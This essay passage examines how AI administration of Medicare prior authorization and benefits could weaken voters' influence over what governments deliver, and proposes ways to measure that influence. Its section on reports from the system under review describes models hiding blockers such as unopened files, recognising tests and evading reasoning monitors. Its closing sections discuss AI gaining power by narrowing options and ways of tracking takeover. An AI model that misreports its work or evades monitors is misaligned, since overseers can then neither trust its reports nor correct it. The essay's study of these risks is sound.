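CMS has tried to keep contractors from profiting when they refuse valid requests. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a clinician to review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the contractor has to pay for each new review. If a doctor resubmits within 120 days and gets approval, or a patient wins an appeal, the contractor loses its payment. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a contractor from the trial.

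How well this works depends on how often people challenge wrong refusals. If doctors and patients got 60 percent of them overturned, the contractor in the example would still earn an average of $180 for each wrong refusal, before the cost of further reviews. The clinicians may also trust the software too much, as the officials in Groothuis and Svensson's study did when software gave them only partial support. These are reasons to check whether contractors are refusing valid requests in order to make money, but they aren't evidence that this is happening.

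The early results show that the trial has delayed care. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, June 2026) reported that doctors and patients were complaining of red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained more information by suing CMS for its records. The first 1,000 pages included contracts, status reports and complaints. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, the EFF's Lena Cohen (2026) concluded that they showed widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. The EFF published over 800 more pages in October, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*.

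The October records include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors about problems in the first three months. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, an article that Newsweek produced with an AI assistant, reports what the letters contained:

- In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The contractor was supposed to decide within three.
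- In Arizona, the contractor had not sent doctors or patients any decision letters.
- In Washington, some letters were blank or incomplete, and CMS questioned the pattern of denials.
- In Ohio, the contractor's online portal missed its January opening date and then an extended deadline in February.

The New Jersey contractor accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona contractor blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said these problems had not affected its clinical reviews. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received in about two weeks.

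In *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, Terzo (2026) highlights 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The wait is a problem, but the number of denials is hard to interpret. Medicare may have been paying for treatments that did not meet its rules, and refusing those would bring delivery closer to the law. Refusing treatments that did meet the rules would widen the implementation gap. Finding out which happened would require independent clinicians to judge random samples of approved requests, refused requests and claims from before the trial.

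So far, WISeR shows an implementation gap in the form of delays, but not decoupling. Some of the delays may be ordinary start-up problems. The effect on Medicare as a whole is likely to be modest in the first year, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, because the services involved account for a small share of spending and relatively few patients use them.

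The trial also raises the question of who made the decision. Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in May that CMS had in effect given the contractors authority over certain claims and should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect. In June a House committee approved a bill that would have barred spending on WISeR, but it stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering a resolution to repeal the trial. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives Congress another chance to stop it.

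## Could AI administration keep laws responsive while results drift away?

Robodebt, Indiana's welfare offices and Medicare's WISeR trial each involved only a few programmes. Kulveit and colleagues consider what might happen if AI systems took over most government work.

Their argument starts with why governments serve people. One reason is elections. Another, which they think may matter even more, is that states depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and interpret and apply the law. A government that treats people badly enough risks losing this help. They think this influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever been able to do without people.

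AI could make all three kinds of help less necessary. Governments would have strong reasons to adopt it, because it could cost less than human officials and apply policies more consistently, and because rival states would be adopting it too. Elections would continue and politicians would still pass laws, but they might increasingly rely on AI advice about which laws to pass, and AI systems might carry out much of what they passed. Oversight boards could remain in place but "struggle to exercise real control", because people might be unable to review such complex systems without using more AI.

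Kulveit and colleagues suggest that such a state could have less crime and petty corruption and better public services. They define a system's "alignment" as how far it gives people what they want, which is close to congruence, but they describe disempowerment as an inability to influence outcomes. A state could therefore become better aligned in their sense while its people lost influence over it, which would leave them much like the subjects of the benevolent ruler.

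They also fear that high-level decisions would themselves lose touch with voters, and even with politicians. Decoupling, in which laws still follow public opinion but delivery drifts away from it, would be a milder case of their scenario, or an earlier stage.

The paper does not measure any state's responsiveness or estimate how likely the scenario is. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which has published a profile of the problem, says it is also very uncertain about the likelihood. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step in a scenario like this does not automatically support the others.

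### Thresholds that no legislature votes on

A statute rarely specifies exactly what software should do. If a law grants a child benefit to the child's "main carer", a model can estimate how likely an applicant is to fit that description, but someone has to decide how high that likelihood must be for the applicant to qualify. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) calls the rules that turn a model's output into an official action a "score-to-action layer". These rules include thresholds, rules for exceptions and requirements to give reasons.

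These rules can cancel out the effect of a law. Suppose 90,000 families score above the threshold and each receives $200 a month, which costs $18 million a month in total. Voters want more generous support, so the legislature raises the payment to $225 but leaves the agency's budget unchanged. The agency then raises the threshold until only 80,000 families qualify. It still spends $18 million a month, so the average payment across the original 90,000 families is still $200, even though the law changed in the direction voters wanted.

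A human agency could do the same thing by telling its caseworkers to be stricter, but it would need most of them to cooperate, and some might tell a journalist. An agency that uses software might need to change only one number.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* argues that the reforms that make AI usable in public administration can also create a vulnerability when the government changes. For example, a new minister could alter the thresholds she inherits without passing a law or persuading any caseworkers. This could make delivery more responsive to voters if she had campaigned on stricter checks. Otherwise, delivery could change without voters having had any say.

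Some choices are too small to write down as rules. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) examines AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Agents working for a public body inevitably make small discretionary decisions about what information to include and how to present it. If an agent summarises a 40-page disability file and leaves out a hospital letter, the official who reads the summary may refuse the claim without knowing the letter exists. Developers test agents on standard sets of tasks, but the paper warns that nobody knows how much those tests differ from real use. An agency therefore cannot tell from the scores how often such omissions would happen.

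### A proxy for the law's aim

Software can also do exactly what an agency asks without achieving the law's purpose. Suppose voters are worried about smog, and parliament raises the number of factory inspections an agency must complete from 1,000 to 2,000 a year. The agency's scheduling system meets the target in the cheapest way, by sending inspectors to small workshops near the office. The number of inspections doubles, but the steelworks that cause most of the pollution get no extra visits, and the air stays dirty. Decisions and delivery have both responded to voters, but conditions have not.

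People follow bad incentives too, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI may follow them more effectively. Inspecting the steelworks takes as long as inspecting five workshops, so a system designed only to maximise the number of inspections would skip it. A human inspector who knows that the steelworks is the real problem might visit it anyway.

The obvious remedy is to change the target, for example to measured emissions. Software might then make conditions more responsive than human inspectors did, because it could direct every inspection to where it would do the most good. But someone has to notice that the old target has failed and be able to replace it. 80,000 Hours suggests that officials may not understand the AI systems running important services well enough to change what those systems do.

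### Officials who refuse, bend or report a rule

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human judgement at every level of government helps it keep meeting people's needs. Suppose a rule stops a benefit if the recipient does not answer a letter within 14 days, and a flood then closes a town's post office for three weeks. Clerks who live nearby would probably delay the cut-offs or telephone head office, but software would stop the payments on the fifteenth day unless someone had planned for floods.

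Clerks' warnings about a harmful rule may matter more than their delay in applying it. If clerks tell their managers, a newspaper or a member of parliament that a rule is causing harm, the legislature can change it for everyone. An agency without clerks loses these warnings as well as the exceptions clerks made.

But officials do not always bend rules on the public's behalf. A caseworker may demand extra proof from unmarried parents, and officials who dislike an elected government's programme may obstruct it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that AI appeals to governments partly because it would not take bribes, build its own base of power or defy orders out of personal conviction, provided that governments could control it.

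Removing these officials could therefore increase or reduce voters' influence. The earlier example of three administrations covered the trade-off between closer adherence to the law and the loss of the side route, but not the value of officials' reports. It also treated all refusals alike, but a police officer who refuses to break up a peaceful protest may protect the public's ability to influence later decisions.

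### Reports from the system under review

Legislators can correct a bad threshold or target only if they find out about it. In an automated agency, much of their information might come from the systems that do the agency's work.

Recent tests of commercial models give a specific reason to worry about this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

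For example, an official in a housing department might ask a model to check 500 building files for fire risks, but 60 of the files will not open. The model checks the other 440 and reports that it has finished. The minister then tells parliament that the department has checked every building.

OpenAI's results come from tests of models, not from observing a government at work. The company found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Human staff hide problems too, as Rajasthan's clinics did with absent nurses. But if hundreds of offices use the same model, their reports may all have the same gap.

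Independent checks can catch such gaps with little effort. An official who tried to open 30 of the 500 files at random would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one that failed. Test cases may be less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety report, repeats OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An agency that submitted invented benefit claims to such a model might learn only how it handles invented claims. Checking a random sample of real cases after the model has dealt with them would avoid this problem.

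### Less need for citizens' cooperation

A state that depends less on its people may have less reason to listen to them. Suppose a city introduces a fee that most residents think is unfair, and 40 percent refuse to pay. If the city has to take each of them to court, it may drop the fee. If software can take the money directly from their bank accounts, refusing to pay no longer puts pressure on the city.

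The same could happen to national taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs how much taxable labour there is. If ε is 1 and capital's share is 40 percent, roughly the current US level, the maximum is 37.5 percent of GDP. If AI raised capital's share to 90 percent, the maximum would fall to about 9 percent. The government would then have to raise most of its money elsewhere, for example by taxing AI companies or the use of their models.

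Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to its citizens. Irwin and colleagues go further, saying that most citizens of oil-rich states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are not poor. The Saudi case better supports the view that people can receive a great deal from a government they cannot vote out.

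Oil money also doesn't always make a state unresponsive. Norway earns a lot from oil, but its agencies are unusually well equipped to carry out its environmental policies. It was already a democracy with capable agencies when it found oil, which may be why the money did less harm. Existing democracies might therefore withstand a shift to taxes on AI better than the comparison with rentier states implies.

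If governments stopped listening, the damage would appear first in the laws they passed. Researchers who study decisions would be well placed to detect that damage, but not a hidden change in a benefit threshold.

### How software could bring delivery closer to the law

Human administration often follows the law badly, so software does not need to be perfect to improve on it.

Software could help with projects that need many approvals, as Oakland's did, because making each approval even slightly more likely greatly improves the chance of obtaining them all. It could plausibly do this where officials refuse approval because a form is incomplete or a document is missing. It would help less where another agency objects to the project itself.

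AI administration could also make it harder for officials to ignore their duties. A system that issued a driving licence only after receiving a test result would close the route Delhi's fixers used, although fixers could still bribe the examiner to record a pass.

Agencies caught in the responsiveness trap could use software to carry out more laws without hiring many more people. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), AI agents could work across separate databases and help people deal with complicated eligibility rules. For example, a widow might report her husband's death once, and an agent could then apply for her survivor's pension and correct her tax and housing records.

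Another risk in the typology is that agents could greatly increase demand for public services by applying on people's behalf. If an office can handle twice as many claims as before but receives three times as many, its backlog will grow. But if the new claimants are entitled to help and would never have applied without an agent, delivery may still move closer to what the law requires.

Speed could also strengthen voters' influence. An agency could apply a new benefit rate to every account on the day it takes effect, so voters would see the result well before the next election and could judge the government by it. If a law turned out badly, the legislature could correct it just as quickly.

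Software can also record why it paid or refused each claim. A parliamentary committee could find out how many people lost a benefit because of one missing document, or apply a proposed rule to last year's cases before voting on it. This would be very difficult if the reasons existed only in caseworkers' memories. But the records would have to be accurate. A program that applies fixed rules can log which rule it used, whereas a language model's explanation of its decision may not describe what produced the decision.

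There is still little evidence of these gains in practice, apart from cases such as the Dutch speeding fines. Even very capable models need local testing. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* warns against assuming that a model's general competence will carry over to a particular administrative task, citing New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to help business owners deal with local bureaucracy.

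Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could make government more efficient, less corrupt and more consistent, but they still think people could lose influence. Efficiency and the absence of human officials would not be enough to cause that loss. Voters would lose influence over what government delivers only if the software departed from the law or the law stopped responding to voters. The second possibility is the stronger part of their argument, because better software would not prevent it. Even if the software carried out every law exactly, politicians could come to depend on AI advice about what to enact, or have less reason to fear the public.

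### Whether institutions will slow the change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention. If government follows the same pattern, agencies could discover many problems before they depend on AI completely.

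Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Their example comes from AI research. But if the gap exists in government too, software might take over checking whether a family's income is below a limit long before it could be trusted to judge whether a child is neglected. Human officials would then still make the decisions where discretion matters most.

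Slow institutions protect voters from a bad system only if they delay its adoption. Once an agency has adopted it, slow institutions can delay its removal, as happened with Robodebt. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions need serious reform. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would look for ways to make testing faster. By the same reasoning, an agency that can refuse 10,000 claims overnight needs to be able to decide appeals in less than a year.

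### Who sets the targets and who sees the results

Who sets the thresholds and targets partly determines whether automation strengthens or weakens voters' influence. If a minister has to publish them and defend them in parliament, they become formal decisions that voters can influence. A contractor's own interests may matter more if it sets them, particularly if it earns money from refusals, as WISeR's contractors do. A legislature cannot debate thousands of thresholds, but it could require its approval for any change affecting more than, say, 1,000 people.

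Who can see the results also matters. A committee that receives only the agency's own figures may never learn about the 60 unopened files or the steelworks that nobody inspected. Auditors who can choose cases at random and contact the people concerned are much more likely to find out.

Even an error that someone notices may not reach voters or politicians. A family that receives a false bill knows something is wrong, but a family that an automatic benefit misses may never have applied, so it has no refusal letter and nothing to appeal. If the system misses 2 percent of a million eligible families, 20,000 families lose money, but few of them may know anyone else has the same problem. Even a successful appeal may help only the person who made it, as with Robodebt, so errors have to reach someone who can change the rule for everyone.

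That person also needs an alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing work to AI does not in itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Indiana was able to return eligibility decisions to local offices partly because 33 of its 92 counties had never switched to the new system. This would have been much harder for a state that had dismissed its last caseworkers ten years earlier.

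### What would count as evidence of decoupling

To show decoupling, researchers would need to compare how closely laws, delivery and conditions followed public opinion before and after automation, since harm or delay alone would not be enough. For example, before automation families might receive 85 cents of each extra dollar the legislature votes for, but only 20 cents afterwards.

Each mechanism would leave different signs.

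| Mechanism | Link that weakens | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Unvoted thresholds | From law to delivery | Thresholds tighten after the legislature raises a benefit |
| Proxy targets | From delivery to conditions | The agency meets its target, but independent readings do not improve |
| Missing officials | From local opinion to delivery, and from officials to legislators | Exceptions and internal complaints fall while successful appeals rise |
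| Self-reporting | From delivery to legislators' knowledge of it | Outside auditors find failures that official reports omit |
| Less need for cooperation | From opinion to law | Laws stop following public opinion |

The last row would be a loss of influence without decoupling, because the laws themselves would no longer be responsive. For the other rows, researchers would also have to rule out ordinary causes. An agency with too few staff can stop responding to new laws without using any AI. Comparing offices that automate at different times, as Wu and Meyer did in Indiana, would help separate the effect of the software from that of a budget cut across all offices.

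Known cases meet only part of this standard. Robodebt was national but involved only one way of calculating debts, and neither Indiana's system nor WISeR covered a whole country. None of the research on these cases followed a change in public opinion through to what people received. The cases show that automated systems can break or weaken particular links between public opinion and what people receive, but not that a whole country's administration has stopped responding to its voters. Kulveit and colleagues do not provide evidence of this either.

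## Measuring influence at several stages at once

The best way to look for decoupling is to measure each link between public opinion and people's lives separately. Comparing opinion with conditions might show that voters had lost influence, but not at which link. In the earlier example, it would also require 625 districts per case, while comparing payments with the law would require only 28.

Every link has to be measured on the same policies, because averages across policies can mislead. Suppose pension laws follow opinion perfectly but the pension office ignores them, while factory inspectors follow the law perfectly but the legislature ignores opinion about factories. The link from opinion to law and the link from law to delivery then each have an average strength of 0.5. Multiplying them suggests that a quarter of any change in opinion reaches delivery, when none of it does.

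### From opinion to law

The usual method is a regression of laws on opinion. To test whether automation has changed the relationship, a researcher can add one term:

D = constants for each place and year + a·P + δ·(P × A) + noise

P is opinion a fixed time earlier, and A is 1 where software administers the benefit and 0 elsewhere. The slope is a without automation and a + δ with it. The constants keep lasting differences between places, or a national recession, from being mistaken for public influence.

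The researcher then runs the same regression with payments (S) in place of the law. Suppose each extra percentage point of support adds $3 a month to the legal benefit, with or without automation. If the same increase adds $2.70 to the average payment under human officials but only 60 cents under software, the law is equally responsive to support in both cases, but delivery is much less responsive under software.

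This requires polls that ask the same question for many years, ideally about how much people want the government to pay. It also requires data from before the software arrived, since places that automate early may differ from the rest.

### From law to delivery

When a law changes, a researcher can apply difference-in-differences to payments, using similar families whom the change did not affect as the comparison:

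pass-through = (change for affected families − change for other families) ÷ change the law requires

A pass-through of 1 means that the whole increase arrived. The same calculation works for inspections or permits.

Trial applications can show whether the agency was right to refuse someone, which payment records cannot. A tester invents a family, works out what the law entitles it to, and submits a claim. Two claims that differ only in whether income is £10 above or below the limit show whether the system applies the income limit. Two that differ only in nationality, where the law treats nationality as irrelevant, show whether the system applies a rule that isn't in the law. Repeating the claims after the law changes shows whether the decisions change with it.

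If all of n trial claims get the right answer, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate for claims of that kind is below about 3 ÷ n. With 300 correct answers, the limit is about 1 percent. Making a false claim is normally illegal, so an official auditor would have to run or authorise the tests. Because some AI models can recognise tests, auditors should also re-decide a random sample of real claims.

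Testers can check the human reviewers too. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests sending overseers examples they should flag and checking whether they do. In Medicare's WISeR trial, for instance, auditors could slip 50 plainly wrong refusals into the clinicians' queue. If the clinicians approved 45 of them, their review would be providing very little oversight.

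A commenter on the post objected that such tests mostly catch the failures testers expect, and miss institutions that are slow to act on errors or unwilling to because they fear liability. Robodebt supports the objection, because the tribunals that ruled against income averaging would have passed this kind of test, yet the scheme continued.

### From delivery to conditions

For the last link, researchers need information from outside the agency. In an independent survey, they can ask a random sample of families what they received, what they earned and whether they went without food or heating. If the survey starts before the law changes and includes families who gain nothing from it, researchers can estimate how much conditions improved for each extra pound delivered. They can also compare families' answers with the agency's payment records.

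### The end of Britain's two-child limit

A recent British reform shows what this would involve. Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, includes a monthly amount for each child. The two-child limit withheld this amount, with some exceptions, for third and later children born on or after 6 April 2017. By April 2025 it affected 469,780 households, according to *Universal Credit claimants statistics on the two child limit policy, April 2025* (2025). The Act abolishing it became law on 18 March 2026 and took effect on 6 April, as the government announced in *Two child limit scrapped*.

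One Act cannot show whether voters influence benefit laws. A researcher would need polls about the limit from before the vote, and similar data on many other benefit changes. If most voters had wanted to keep the limit, its abolition would be evidence against responsiveness, even if it helped many children.

Delivery is easier to examine. According to the charity Contact, the extra amount is £303.94 a month per child, and the Department for Work and Pensions adds it automatically for existing claimants. *Annex C CPS report policy delivery updates and evaluations* records that the government raised Universal Credit's standard allowance by 6.2 percent on the same day, so part of any increase in payments was unrelated to the limit. If payments rose by £320 for families with one newly eligible child and by £35 for similar families with two children, the pass-through would be (320 − 35) ÷ 303.94,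 or about 94 percent.

A separate law, the benefit cap, complicates the calculation by limiting the total a household can receive. Because of the cap, about 50,000 families would gain nothing from the change and another 20,000 would gain only part of the increase, according to The Independent's *50,000 families to gain nothing despite end of two child benefit cap* (2026). If 470,000 families each had one newly eligible child, and those 20,000 got half the increase, the average pass-through would be 87 percent even if the department made no mistakes. A researcher should therefore compare payments with what all the relevant laws together require.

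Counting payments rather than entitlements also matters. Save the Children's *Two child limit fact sheet* gives the government's forecast that 480,000 households would benefit in 2026/27. In July the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit claimants statistics on the two child limit policy, April 2026* (2026) included a count of households "likely to see an increase". Neither figure shows how many families got the right amount.

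Official estimates of the effect on poverty have a similar weakness. The department forecast in *Removing the two-child limit on Universal Credit* that 450,000 fewer children would be in relative poverty by 2029/30. Timms (2026), a minister in the department, explained in a written answer to parliament that the figure comes from a simulation based on household characteristics, caseload forecasts and benefit rules. The simulation applies the new rules to families on paper, so it would produce the same figure even if a computer fault stopped half the payments. It therefore mainly measures the decision (D), although it looks like a measure of conditions (W).

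In November, *New stats show 300,000 children have been lifted from poverty* (Mahmood, 2026) reported new figures for the whole country, and *Scrapping the two-child benefit cap lifts 20,000 people out of poverty* (Good News For The UK, 2026) gave the department's figure of 15,600 children for Scotland. These figures appeared less than eight months after the change, before anyone could have surveyed a full year of incomes. Before using such figures as evidence about W, a researcher should find out whether statisticians observed the fall in poverty or simulated it.

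Living standards can provide earlier evidence. *Sharp drop in children going without food after two-child limit end* (McRae, 2026) reports that far fewer large families were going without food and heating. For *How two child limit affected children and families*, the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that campaigned against the limit, gathered accounts from before the change through an online survey and 19 interviews with affected parents. These accounts are independent of the department and help explain how the limit did harm. But parents who answer a campaign group's survey may not be typical, and a study of affected families alone has no comparison group.

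### Warning signs and innocent explanations

The table sets out what a researcher would record for a reform like this one.

| Stage | What to record | Warning sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Answers to the same poll question each year | None at this stage | Not applicable |
| Decision | Amount, eligibility rules, start date and related laws | None, since under decoupling laws still follow opinion | Not applicable |
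| Delivery | Payment per eligible family, each month | Pass-through is lower than after earlier changes | Delay, low take-up or another law |
| Condition | Poverty and hardship in large and small families | Payments rise but hardship does not fall | Recession, higher rents or delay |

Delay is the easiest explanation to check. If pass-through rises from 40 percent in the first month to 95 percent by the sixth, the agency was slow, but if it stays at 40 percent, there is another cause. Conditions can take years to change. The department estimated that the limit was keeping about 300,000 children in poverty in 2025/26, and that number would have grown as the limit applied to more children. A researcher who expected the full 450,000 in the first year would wrongly conclude that a third of the effect was missing.

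A recession could push families into poverty as the payments arrive. Comparing large families with two-child families in the same area helps separate the two effects, since both groups face similar job markets. The comparison is imperfect because large families may have fewer working parents. They may also gain more from the September 2026 extension of free school meals to all children in households on Universal Credit.

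Low take-up requires splitting the share of eligible families who get the full amount into two parts:

share paid in full = share who claim × share of claimants paid in full

If 80 percent of eligible families claim and the agency pays 95 percent of those claimants correctly, 76 percent of eligible families get the full amount. A fall to 57 percent could mean that only 60 percent now claim, or that the agency now pays only 71 percent of claimants correctly. A system can also reduce claims, as Indiana's new system probably did by discouraging people from applying. Existing Universal Credit claimants did not have to apply for the extra amount, so low take-up would be a poor excuse for missing payments.

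Even a gap that remained after all these checks would show only one failure of delivery. The evidence of decoupling would be stronger if pass-through fell after automation across several reforms, including cuts. Inefficiency alone would not explain why an agency applied every cut immediately but paid only half of each increase.

### Which stage to use in each policy area

A workable rule is to measure both the last stage at which a realistic change in the law would have a detectable effect and the stage before it. With the usual 80 percent power, the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate.

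Suppose a study of child poverty has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so it can detect a change of about 0.8 points. W would be a good outcome for studying a reform as large as the expanded American tax credit. The effect of an extra $2 a month would be far too small to detect, so a study of that increase should measure effects only as far as payments. The right stage to measure depends on the size of the reform as well as the policy area.

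| Policy area | Government's control over the condition | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Access to abortion, executions | Nearly complete | Conditions and delivery |
| Health insurance coverage, income poverty | Strong when the reform is large | Delivery and conditions |
| Air quality, infant health | Partial | Delivery, and conditions if there are data from many places |
| Crime, unemployment, economic growth | Weak over a few years | Decisions and delivery |

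Where people care about the policy itself, as many do with the death penalty, researchers should also include D.

The rule should not excuse governments from responsibility for unemployment or crime. Voters care about both, and researchers should keep recording them. But if unemployment barely changes after a reform, that is weak evidence that voters had no influence.

### When a measure becomes a target

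Governments and agencies that know how researchers will judge them can improve their scores without giving the public more influence.

A government judged by its decisions can pass popular laws without funding them, much as other governments have adopted anti-corruption laws for show. Researchers can make this harder by counting a law only after it has a budget and a start date, and by checking whether another rule cancels it.

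Agencies judged by delivery can improve their results by changing what they count. Suppose 100 eligible families claim a benefit and the agency pays 60 of them. If it reclassifies 30 of the 40 refused claims as "incomplete" and leaves them out, its success rate rises from 60 to 86 percent, although no family has received more money. An outside body should therefore decide which families belong in the total.

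A new definition can change measured conditions even when real conditions stay the same. Full Fact's *Child poverty and the two-child benefit limit* explains that estimates for the same reform varied with the measure and the period. CPAG used relative poverty and said that ending the limit would immediately lift 350,000 children out of poverty. The Institute for Fiscal Studies used absolute poverty and estimated 630,000 in the long run. Neither figure is dishonest, but a government could pick whichever looked better if it were free to choose after the event. Researchers should name the measure and the date before the law changes.

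A fixed poverty line also leaves room for manipulation. Suppose 1,000 families are £10 a week below the line and another 1,000 are £100 below it. With £10,000 a week, a government can lift every family in the first group out of poverty or only 100 in the second. If it wants the lowest poverty rate, it will give the poorest families nothing. Publishing how far people are below the line would expose this. It would also show gains that the rate misses, such as those of the 700,000 children CPAG expected to become less poor without leaving poverty.

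Measuring several stages makes manipulation harder. If an agency exaggerates its payments, its figures will not match what families report in an independent survey. This protection disappears if the agency supplies both sets of figures.

### Proposals for tracking disempowerment

Several researchers have proposed ways to detect whether people are losing power to AI. Most of these methods would track who or what makes decisions, rather than how much outcomes depend on what the public wants.

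The political indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggest include the complexity of legislation, AI's role in law and policy, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. The first two describe how governments make decisions, and both could increase while laws remained responsive. Legislation was also becoming more complex long before AI could draft it. The third is much closer to influence, but a researcher would still have to choose D, S or W as the outcome.

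Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make a more formal proposal in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision together, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

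On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If they take a third seat, none does, and the AI systems can outvote the people.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe how AI can gain power without a vote, by controlling which options reach the people who decide. If an AI system reduces 20 possible benefit reforms to three, the board may still consist of five people, but they can choose only from those three.

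These measures concern D, or individual rulings when a panel decides cases. They do not measure the public's influence, because five human board members can ignore the voters. Moon and Boudreaux warn of an end point where a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also be such a coalition, so keeping humans in charge of decisions does not by itself keep the public in charge.

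RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. Override rates are ambiguous on their own, because a fall from 10 to 2 percent could mean that the software had improved or that the reviewers had stopped checking. Planting errors in the AI's recommendations would show which had happened, because reviewers who were still checking would catch them.

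According to the forum post, heavy AI use does not necessarily mean disempowerment, since people who have AI write all their code may be getting more of what they want. The post suggests adding interviews, people's own reports of whether they feel disempowered, and tests of whether they can predict a system's behaviour. Its test of overseers is best suited to the delivery stage, because it can show whether human review still corrects individual cases.

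Other proposals measure something further from government. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in people's use of AI models, and distinguishes it from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The paper matters mainly for P, because a poll records people's preferences but cannot show whether an AI model has distorted them. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and government. *The AI Power Disparity Index* would measure the power of companies and others to shape AI itself.

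| Proposal | What it would track | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Complexity of laws, AI's role in politics, effect of democratic mechanisms | Decisions, except the last, which leaves the outcome open |
| Moon and Boudreaux | Who belongs to decisive coalitions | Decisions |
| RAND interview | Overrides, time to decide, scope of AI authority | Decisions, or delivery when AI handles cases |
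| *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* | Whether overseers catch planted errors, among other tests | Mainly delivery |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Disempowerment of individual AI users | Preferences |

None of these proposals would track how a change in public opinion affects the law and then the payments families receive. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. An audit of a benefits office could provide the missing information by checking whether payments followed the last few changes in the law as closely as they did before the office adopted AI.
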